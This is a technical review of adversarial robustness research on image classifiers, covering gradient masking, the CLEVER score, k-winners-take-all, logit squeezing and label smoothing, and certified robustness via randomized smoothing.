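In the ReLU network, the softmax made the gradients vanish. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Once the correct logit leads the others by roughly a hundred, the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, so p − y is zero and no gradient reaches the pixels. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the output layer before computing the gradient, which divides every logit by the same number. The logits stay in the same order, so the predicted labels don't change, but the gradients become usable. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

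Without the source code, they could not rule out differences between their networks and the originals, so they claimed only that no one had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. Still, their networks had similar activations and similarly uneven weights, which makes another explanation for the robustness unlikely. The uneven weights evidently offered little protection once the gradients worked.

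A network can saturate its softmax even without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found this in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which tests classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that ordinary training produces extreme confidence. On a standard 20-layer network, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 1,000 test bubbles, half filled and half empty. A linear classifier did not have this problem. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the zero gradients by using a loss built from logits, which they describe as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's.

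### A safety score built from gradients

Flat regions can also distort robustness estimates that do not rely on attacks. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Weng and colleagues wanted to estimate a lower bound, a distance within which no attack can succeed. They called their score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) and tried it on defences including bounded ReLU.

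Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of some other class. Suppose that within a distance R of the image x₀, g never changes by more than L for each unit of distance. Then g stays positive, and the other class cannot win, as long as

‖δ‖ < g(x₀) / L and ‖δ‖ ≤ R

With a lead of 5 and L = 10, for example, no change shorter than 0.5 can bring the other class level. The result is a theorem, and it holds for any attack. The difficulty is finding L, which for L2 distance is the length of the steepest gradient of g anywhere in the ball. Nobody can check every point in 784 dimensions, so Weng and colleagues estimated it:

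1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest length.
2. Do this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. In the limit, the largest of many random values can follow only three families of distributions, and this is the one with a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as L and divide g(x₀) by it. The score cannot exceed 5.

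This takes about half a million gradients for each image and target class. For networks with and without the cap, Weng and colleagues compared the average scores with the average L2 distances at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. The target was the runner-up class, a random class or the least likely one.

| Network | Runner-up: attack | Runner-up: score | Random: attack | Random: score | Least likely: attack | Least likely: score |
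|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.504 | 0.987 | 2.005 | 1.227 | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, bounded | 1.404 | 1.583 | 1.923 | 2.565 | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.407 | 0.140 |

On MNIST, the cap roughly doubled the average score for random targets, from 1.227 to 2.565, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 1.923. If every image's score were a true lower bound, the average score could not exceed the average attack distance. For at least some images, then, the score was higher than the distance to a known adversarial example. The same happened with the other two kinds of target.

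With bounded ReLU, attack distances fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 for every kind of target. Weng and colleagues nevertheless called it ineffective only on CIFAR-10, where the score also fell, and took the higher MNIST scores as a sign that the defended network was more resilient. The attack distances don't support that distinction. Carlini and Wagner had measured small gains from bounded ReLU, so the two groups disagree on whether it helps or hurts, as one would expect if its effect is smaller than the variation between training runs.

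The score may have gone wrong partly because of where the samples fall. In 784 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and fewer than one random point in seven million is within 4.9 of the centre of a ball of radius 5. The procedure therefore almost never samples at a distance of about 2, where the attack works. A typical sample is a very noisy image with each pixel off by about 0.18, and noise that heavy could push many units past the cap, where gradients are small. This explanation is a guess, but it fits another estimate in the paper, which uses the slopes between pairs of sampled points. For random targets on MNIST, that estimate rose from 9.6 without a cap to 37.5 with one.

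### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) objected to CLEVER on more general grounds in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He argued that CLEVER only estimates a bound rather than proving one, and that gradient masking can make the estimate as wrong as the result of any failed attack.

His counterexample puts a staircase in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network g, so that the new network is f(x) = g(h(x)) with

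h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

The function rounds each pixel up to the next of c levels. With c = 255, this is the precision of an ordinary image file, so f and g have practically the same outputs and adversarial examples. But f is constant between rounding thresholds, and a random point almost never lands exactly on a threshold. All the sampled gradients are therefore zero, and CLEVER evaluates the network as if it were a constant function that no attack can change.

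CLEVER's theorem does not cover functions with jumps. Goodfellow anticipated this objection and replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant. Samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. With half a million samples of 784 pixels each, the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in 400 million of the brightness range for the samples to have a good chance of missing them all, but exact arithmetic allows ramps that narrow. On a real computer, rounding makes all functions move in small jumps anyway. Goodfellow cited Brendel and Bethge's saturated sigmoids as a case where this problem had already misled an attack, and he warned that someone who gets a high CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has silently failed.

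Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is intended for designers who know how their own network works and can therefore deal with a staircase. Such designers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had introduced for attacks. The network runs with the staircase in place, but backpropagation treats it as h(x) = x. Weng, Zhang and colleagues applied BPDA to a 121-layer photograph classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients, and the masking no longer inflated the score. For random targets, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 when each colour channel was reduced to 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

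They also argued that saturation is not a problem because CLEVER works with logits, and that sampling widely should escape small regions of misleading gradients. Using logits avoids the saturated softmax that caused the problem in Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network, but not the saturated hidden units that caused it in their sigmoid network. The reply therefore works when the designer knows where the masking is. It does not answer Goodfellow's point about silent failures, and the inflated MNIST score for bounded ReLU did not involve a staircase.

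### An activation function built to break gradients

Gradient masking is usually an unintended side effect of a defence, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without giving up accuracy, so they tried to make them hard to find.

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, a layer with the values 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 outputs (2.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the second value by 0.02, the output becomes (0, 2.01, 0). The next layer then uses a different set of weights, so its values jump too, which can change the winners there as well. A gradient computed at the original image doesn't describe how the network behaves beyond the first of these jumps.

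Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even a small change to the image is very likely to change the set of winners. Changes to the weights alter this set much less often, so the network can still learn. They also thought the design was immune to BPDA, because an attacker would need a smooth substitute for every layer and the substitutes' errors would build up.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and k set to a tenth of each layer, the k-WTA network's lowest accuracy under any attack tested was 13.1%, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, k-WTA scored 50.7% and ReLU 43.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about four points. The k-WTA paper also checked for gradient masking and reported that transfer attacks did less damage than white-box ones, as expected without masking.

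Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry chose k-WTA as the first case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss went up and down without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Plotting the loss around an image showed that this happened because the loss was a series of plateaus, and changing the input by less than 0.1% was enough to jump from one to the next.

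But the plateaus, taken together, had an overall slope. At each step of their attack, they estimated the average slope around the current point from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the permitted change. Averaging smoothed out the jumps and left a useful direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary k-WTA network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA had made adversarial training almost useless. This makes sense because adversarial training only teaches a network to resist the examples that the training attack finds, and with k-WTA that attack found few good ones.

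The transfer test did not reveal this because transfer attacks are weak. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of 50% accuracy. The successful attack used existing techniques, though it needed about two million perturbed images for each image it attacked.

### Checking for masked gradients

k-WTA fell to an adaptive attack. Under the rules that Athalye and colleagues set out for such attacks, a defender who then changes the defence has to face a new one. They also recommend scoring each image by the best of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a different half of the images. Reported separately, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves none.

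Designing a new attack for every defence takes time, so researchers have looked for quicker warning signs. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) proposed comparing FGSM with stronger attacks. If the gradient at the image points in a useful direction, the gap between their results should be small. The table gives some of his results on CIFAR-10 with a distortion of 8, as percentages of images classified correctly. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and Adversarial Interpolation is a published defence.

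| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Undefended, 100 epochs | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM-trained, ε = 16 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-trained, ε = 8 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM examples than on clean images but got every PGD example wrong. Its loss rose steeply close to the image and then fell again, so a single large step overshot the peak and failed to fool the network. Adversarial Interpolation withstood even PGD, which shows that resisting an iterative attack is not enough to prove a defence robust. Its accuracy was still 4% under PGD with no limit on distortion, which is one of the older warning signs of misleading gradients.

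The undefended network trained for 100 epochs kept 43% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. A large gap between the two therefore means that FGSM is unreliable on that network, but does not show that a defence caused the problem.

Another check compares the gradient with the loss itself. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for photograph classifiers, does this for ten random directions v around each image. It compares the slope that the gradient predicts along v with the measured slope,

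( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η,

for step sizes η from 0.01 down to 0.0001. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge. Both halves of the check are necessary. A saturated network would pass the comparison easily, since both slopes would be zero, and only the size of the gradient would give it away. Even together they leave room for error. A gradient can be accurate over a distance of 0.01 and useless over the distance an attacker has to cover, which was the problem with the FGSM-trained network.

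*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a blunter test for defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one such defence, the attack worked about as well when random noise replaced the compressor's gradient. The real gradient was evidently of no use to the attacker, so the defence's apparent robustness was probably due to gradient masking.

Some recent work tries to automate the whole process. Talluri (2026) presents *Auto-ART*, an open-source toolkit with more than 50 attacks that screens a network for masking before running the attacks that need a lot of computation. He reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. That figure measures false alarms, not how many masked networks the screen missed, which matters more to someone relying on a clean result. Talluri also summarises work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found masking in TRADES,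 a widely used form of adversarial training, at certain settings. Their remedies included adding Gaussian noise. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) borrows a method from privacy research and plants special test cases during training. It found systematic weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed, in defences with and without proven guarantees.

The 2020 paper that defeated k-WTA stated that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Two of its authors, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped measure how well language models could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave models the paper and code for each of 75 defences and asked them to write a working attack. One agent succeeded on 75% of the 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but on only 13% of the 51 taken from researchers' own code. The best agent on researchers'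 code succeeded on 21%. These results are from March 2025, and current models would very probably do better. Most of the difficulty seems to have come from messy code, which is a problem for human researchers too. The majority of the defences that Carlini and colleagues tried to include would not run after a few hours' work.

### Was the 2017 defence masking its gradients?

The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack could follow the gradients of networks defended with bounded ReLU and noise training, so attackers did not need any of these special attacks. In this respect, the defence differs from saturated sigmoids and k-WTA, where standard attacks failed.

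Gradient masking may still explain why the FGSM results looked so good, if noise training curves the loss around each image. But Gomes's undefended network also withstood FGSM nearly half the time, so the weakness of the attack may be enough to explain them.

Another possibility is that the gradients were exactly zero. This would explain why FGSM so often failed to change the label in the 2017 white-box test even as the attacker increased ε. Noise training also tends to widen the gap between logits, which can saturate the softmax and produce such zeros. Shafahi and colleagues' results count against this idea. Their PGD attack used the cross-entropy loss, so a saturated softmax would have disabled it, yet it cut a noise-trained network's accuracy to under 3%. However, they tested different networks from those in the 2017 test, so the question remains open.

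Ford and colleagues suggested testing a defence without an attack, by checking whether it also improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. Under their half-space formula, a defence that really moves the decision boundary away from an image should also reduce errors in noise. They tried the test on several defences for photograph classifiers that researchers already knew to hide gradients, including JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and random resizing. None did better in noise than an undefended network, so a few minutes of testing could have warned their designers.

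The test is no help for a network trained on noise, because that training improves its performance in noise whether or not an attacker has to make much larger changes to fool it. The test can also miss robustness, since Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small L∞ changes without any improvement in noise. Evaluating the 2017 defence therefore requires running a strong attack and measuring how large a change it needs to fool the network.

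## Noise training combined with small logits

The closest successor to the 2017 defence kept the Gaussian noise but replaced the cap on hidden neurons' outputs with a penalty that keeps the logits small. Its proponents reported that it matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a fraction of the computation. However, similar networks lost nearly all their accuracy when attackers used PGD with larger steps and thousands of starting points.

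### Three ways to keep logits small

The idea came out of a control experiment. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. For comparison, they also paired clean images at random, so most pairs came from different classes. To their surprise, this also produced networks that resisted PGD on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This method, clean logit pairing, minimises

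J + λ · average of ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖² over random pairs x, x′ in the batch,

where J is the usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that must give a 3 and an 8 similar logits has little room for large ones. Kannan and colleagues therefore suspected that small logits explained the result, and they tried penalising the size of the logits directly. They called this logit squeezing. In the version that Shafahi and colleagues used, the loss is

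J + β · ‖Z‖,

where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the logits in the batch.

Label smoothing, one of the rival defences in the 2017 experiments, has a similar effect. With K classes and a smoothing parameter α, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for every other class. For ten classes and α = 0.95, the targets are 14.5% and 9.5%. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show how this limits the logits. If Mᵢ is the correct class's lead over class i, the loss is

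(α/K) · Σ Mᵢ + log(1 + Σ exp(−Mᵢ)).

The logarithm is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the leads grow, while the added sum rises. The two terms balance when every lead equals log(K/α − K + 1), or about 0.42 for α = 0.95 and K = 10. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the logits of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network ranged from about −5 to 15.

Kannan and colleagues got their best results with clean logit pairing by adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and they also used noise with logit squeezing. Their MNIST network trained with logit squeezing had 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, and the squeezing penalty added almost no computation.

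### The logit gap and the gradient gap

Shafahi and colleagues tried to explain why small logits might help. They treated the network as linear near an image and estimated the smallest L∞ change that would make a wrong class j overtake the correct class i:

ε ≈ (Zᵢ − Zⱼ) / ‖∇Zᵢ − ∇Zⱼ‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator is the gradient gap, which is the absolute difference between the two logits' gradients at each pixel, summed over all pixels. The gradient gap measures how fast an attacker can close the logit gap.

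The earlier linear unit has a margin, or logit gap, of 4.6 and 784 weights of size 0.05. Its gradient gap is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so the attacker needs a change of 4.6 / 39.2, or about 0.117 per pixel. If every logit is half as large, the logit gap is 2.3 and the gradient gap is 19.6, so the attacker still needs 0.117. Shrinking the logits helps only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor. If training halves the logit gap but reduces the gradient gap to a fifth, the required change rises to 2.3 / 7.84, or about 0.29.

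Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both the logit gap and the gradient gap, but the gradient gap much more. They wondered whether reducing the logits would also reduce the gradients. Without noise, it did not. An MNIST network trained with label smoothing at α = 0.2 scored 99.36% on clean images and 0.00% under white-box PGD. A network trained with logit squeezing at β = 2 also scored 0.00% under attack, and only 64.14% on clean images.

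A hard cap on the logits doesn't help either. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, passed the logits through tanh, which keeps them within fixed limits. Because tanh never reaches those limits, training keeps enlarging the inputs to tanh, and the layers below remain as sensitive as before. Kanai and colleagues got better results with a function that peaks at an input of about 2.4 and then declines, so that enlarging the input past that point no longer raises the logit.

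Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that changing the scale of the logits can make a model look more robust than it is. They multiplied the logits of a language model that classifies film reviews by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. Accuracy under a word-swapping attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, but most of the gain disappeared when the attacker scaled the logits back.

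The linear estimate can overstate robustness because it uses only the gradients at the original image. A network whose gradients are small at the image but large a little further away will get a high accuracy estimate and still be easy to fool. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the linear estimate predicted 54.97% accuracy at a distortion of 8, close to the 56.22% measured under FGSM, but PGD reduced accuracy to 45.84%.

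### Why noise makes a difference

Shafahi and colleagues argued that a penalty on the logits shapes the network only at the training images, and that adding noise extends the penalty's effect to the surrounding points. Their measurements on MNIST fit this account. Label smoothing alone reduced the logit gap enough to cancel the benefit of smaller gradients. When noise was added, the gradient gap fell sharply.

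The small-noise penalty derived earlier suggests why. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so an ordinary network can reduce it by becoming more confident. Label smoothing prevents this by limiting confidence. If it holds p at 80% instead of 99%, p(1 − p) rises from about 0.01 to 0.16, so noise penalises the slope of the margin about 16 times as strongly. The network can then reduce the penalty only by flattening its response. But it does so only near the noisy copies used in training, and an attacker can search elsewhere.

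Combining noise training with small logits gave much higher accuracy under a standard attack than either method alone. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, a network trained with noise alone had 11.75% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and adding logit squeezing with β = 2 raised this to 79.13%. The best smoothed network, trained for two million iterations, reached 83.60%, about ten percentage points below adversarial training.

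### The claim to beat adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues reported better results than with adversarial training. They used a large network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and allowed changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with σ on the same 255-step scale.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, logits |
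|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68 | 76.37 | 52.55 | 48.78 |
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49 | 72.08 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70 | 64.77 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| PGD examples | 87.25 | 56.22 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

The squeezed networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images and under every attack in the table. They trained for 160,000 iterations, which took about a quarter of the computation that adversarial training needed.

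The two PGD columns show, however, that the smoothed network's measured accuracy depends heavily on the loss used in the attack. Changing the loss changed accuracy by about one point for the adversarially trained network and 13 points for the smoothed one. Another smoothed network, with σ = 40 and longer training, had 46.82% accuracy with one loss and 19.27% with the other. When two versions of an attack give such different results, at least one is missing many adversarial examples, and the other may be missing some too.

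Shafahi and colleagues did test the squeezed network with σ = 30 further. Repeating PGD from nine random starting points lowered its accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86%. Using the logit loss and more steps did more damage:

| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.73 | 45.33 | 42.36 | 41.58 | 40.94 |

They acknowledged that the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one against attacks this strong, but they saw no sign of gradient masking. The loss looked smooth when they plotted it around eight images, and PGD with no effective limit on distortion reduced accuracy to zero. But with a limit of 50, more than six times the usual one, a 30-step attack still left 14.48% accuracy, which suggests that PGD was failing to find some adversarial examples. They reported no test that combined many steps with many restarts, and none that used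 larger steps at a distortion of 8.

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where a squeezed network's accuracy fell from 37.08% under seven steps of PGD to 26.00% under 200. That was still higher than an adversarially trained network's 16.50%, but that network had trained on a weak, two-step version of PGD.

### Larger steps and thousands of restarts

Kannan and colleagues had not released their squeezed or clean-paired networks, so Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained new ones with Gaussian noise for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They searched for the PGD step size and number of steps that made the attack most effective, and restarted it from many random points.

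On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 and the tuned attack took 200 steps of about 0.2. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 out of 255, the default attack took 10 steps of 2 and the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and training | Default PGD | Tuned, one start | Tuned, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
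| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, PGD examples | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD examples | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

"Many" means 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Under the default attack on CIFAR-10, the squeezed network looked more robust than the adversarially trained one. The stronger attack reversed the order, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy was still only 6.7%.

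Plots of the loss around individual images explain the difference. Around many MNIST images, the squeezed and paired networks had loss surfaces with several separate peaks. PGD climbs from its starting point, so it can get stuck on a low peak and miss a higher one within the permitted distance where the network gives a wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues had found that runs from different starting points reached similar losses on adversarially trained networks, so restarts mattered much less for those networks.

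Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of each of the 10,000 runs on individual images. With ten classes, a loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3, guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and another class must have a higher one. For some images, only rare starting points led to a loss that high. If one start in a thousand works, nine starts have less than a 1% chance of including one that does, while 10,000 are almost certain to, so the small drop after nine restarts in Shafahi and colleagues' check is weak evidence.

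Step size matters for a similar reason. The MNIST attack can move a pixel up to 0.3 above or below its original value, a range of 0.6. Forty steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4, so a pixel that starts at one end of the range cannot reach the other. Steps of about 0.2 cross the range in three or four moves and can jump over narrow peaks that would stop a smaller step.

Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that avoids exact gradients by estimating which direction increases the loss from its values at many random points. With a single start, SPSA left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, far higher than under tuned PGD.

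The original method of pairing clean images with adversarial ones held up better in some of these tests. It kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attack, which suggests that the adversarial examples provided the robustness. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced a network trained this way to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

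### Do the two evaluations conflict?

The CIFAR-10 results from Mosbach and colleagues and from Shafahi and colleagues are hard to compare. Mosbach and colleagues allowed twice the distortion, 16 rather than 8, and attacked a much smaller network, a 20-layer ResNet. Their noise had a standard deviation of about 15 steps out of 255 and their penalty strength was 0.25, while Shafahi and colleagues used 20 or 30 steps and a strength of 10. The penalty strengths are not directly comparable because the formulas may differ, but Shafahi and colleagues deliberately used aggressive settings. The fall to 1.7% in Mosbach and colleagues' test therefore does not prove that Shafahi and colleagues' network would fall as far at a distortion of 8.

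The MNIST experiments are much closer to each other. Both groups used noise with σ = 0.5, a penalty strength of 0.5, the same distortion and an architecture taken from Mądry and colleagues. Under 40-step PGD, Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network scored 72.44% and Mosbach and colleagues' scored 70.6%. The tuned attack reduced Mosbach and colleagues' score to 5.0%, and it would very probably do similar damage to Shafahi and colleagues' network. Kannan and colleagues' 86.4% is harder to dismiss this way, because the later networks did not reproduce it even under the default attack.

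Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Shafahi and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks. Their 2019 paper does not discuss the Mosbach evaluation. In the reading notes *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Li (2020) lists the paper as withdrawn from a 2019 conference. Li mentions that reviewers had offered evidence of gradient masking, but thought they had treated the paper unfairly. The 40.94% accuracy left after the 1,000-step attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's robustness, and probably a loose one.

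### Later tests of label smoothing

Later work gives more reason to doubt that figure, although it mostly tested label smoothing without noise. Fu and colleagues compared a large CIFAR-10 network trained with α = 0.9 with an adversarially trained one, at a distortion of 8. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, and ODI varies the starting points by pushing the logits in random directions.

| Attack | Smoothed | PGD-trained |
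|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| Auto-PGD | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| PGD from 20 ODI starts | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD examples from an undefended network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Smaller steps made the attack on the smoothed network weaker, even though there were twice as many of them. Examples made on an undefended network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy far more than ordinary white-box PGD did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. By contrast, the PGD-trained network's accuracy hardly changed between the white-box attacks.

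*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) proposes another explanation for PGD's failure. An attack on the margin tries to lower the correct logit while raising a wrong one, and one of these gradients can dominate the other. An attack that first follows the gradient of one logit, and then that of the difference between the two, reduced a label-smoothed network's accuracy to 0.00%, compared with 10.86% under PGD. Label smoothing also raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under the stronger attack its accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) similarly found that heavy smoothing can mask gradients during adversarial training.

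Kanai and colleagues offer the best evidence that small logits do more than hide gradients. They used Square Attack, which changes square patches of an image at random and needs no gradients. After 5,000 tries per image, a large CIFAR-10 network had 0.2% accuracy without a defence, 30.2% with logit squeezing and 38.4% with label smoothing. Small logits evidently make random search harder, which may help against an attacker with a limited number of tries. But accuracy under random search is also only an upper bound on accuracy under stronger attacks, and the white-box attacks on other smoothed networks found adversarial examples for nearly every image.

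### Penalising the gradients directly

Researchers are still studying training on softer outputs. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to untargeted gradient-based attacks from dividing the logits by a large constant during training. Earlier tests with the same kind of attack had overestimated the robustness of label smoothing.

A more promising approach is to penalise the gradients directly rather than rely on small logits to reduce them. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports results within about five percentage points of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, in less than half the training time, and checks them with gradient-free attacks. On ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at a distortion of 4 out of 255,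 against 56.12% for the best adversarial training. Its method trains only on ordinary images and takes 60% as much computation as adversarial training with three-step PGD.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids computing gradients with respect to the pixels. It reports better robustness on MNIST, although the simplest version lowered accuracy on clean images by one to two points. Researchers still measure such methods against adversarial training, which Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, call the most effective defence.

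## Averaging over noise: from training trick to guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses the same noise training as the 2017 defence but changes how the classifier answers. At test time it makes many noisy copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the class the network picks most often. Unlike the network alone, this vote comes with a proof that no change to the image smaller than a certain L2 distance can alter the answer.

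Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest form of this guarantee for Gaussian noise. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with the first such guarantee, which used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. That guarantee and a later one both understated how robust the vote is.

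### Voting on noisy copies

Call the noise-trained network f. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ f(x + ε) = c ], where ε ~ N(0, σ²) for each pixel.

No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Train f on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the test image and take the most frequent class, A, as a guess.
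3. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
4. From that count, compute a lower bound on A's true share of the vote, using a method that overstates the share at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If the lower bound is above one half, return A and a certified radius, the distance within which the vote provably stays the same. Otherwise abstain.

The third step needs new copies because the winner of a small sample often leads partly by chance, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share.

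The proof holds for any f, but a network that has never trained on noise tends to spread its votes across classes. Noise training fixes this. Cohen and colleagues show that minimising the usual loss on noisy copies approximately maximises the correct class's share of the vote, so the training objective from 2017 suits smoothing much better than its original purpose. The σ used in training should match the one used in the vote, because a mismatch lowered certified accuracy, the percentage of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a stated distance. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

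### The theorem and its worst case

Let pA be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and pB an upper bound on the share of any other class. The theorem states that g returns the same class for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as before.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. It assumes only that f classifies at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x as A. The attacker adds a fixed change δ, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The proof then determines how small A's share could become.

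The worst f would place B's region where the move adds the most votes. The noise around x + δ outweighs the noise around x by a factor that grows steadily in the direction of δ, so B's region should be everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to keep its share pA around x, this boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) away. After the move it is closer by ‖δ‖, and A's share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

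This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, the same argument shows that the runner-up's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), so the top class keeps the larger share as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The noise in this example has a typical length of 194 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph, more than 160 times the certified radius.

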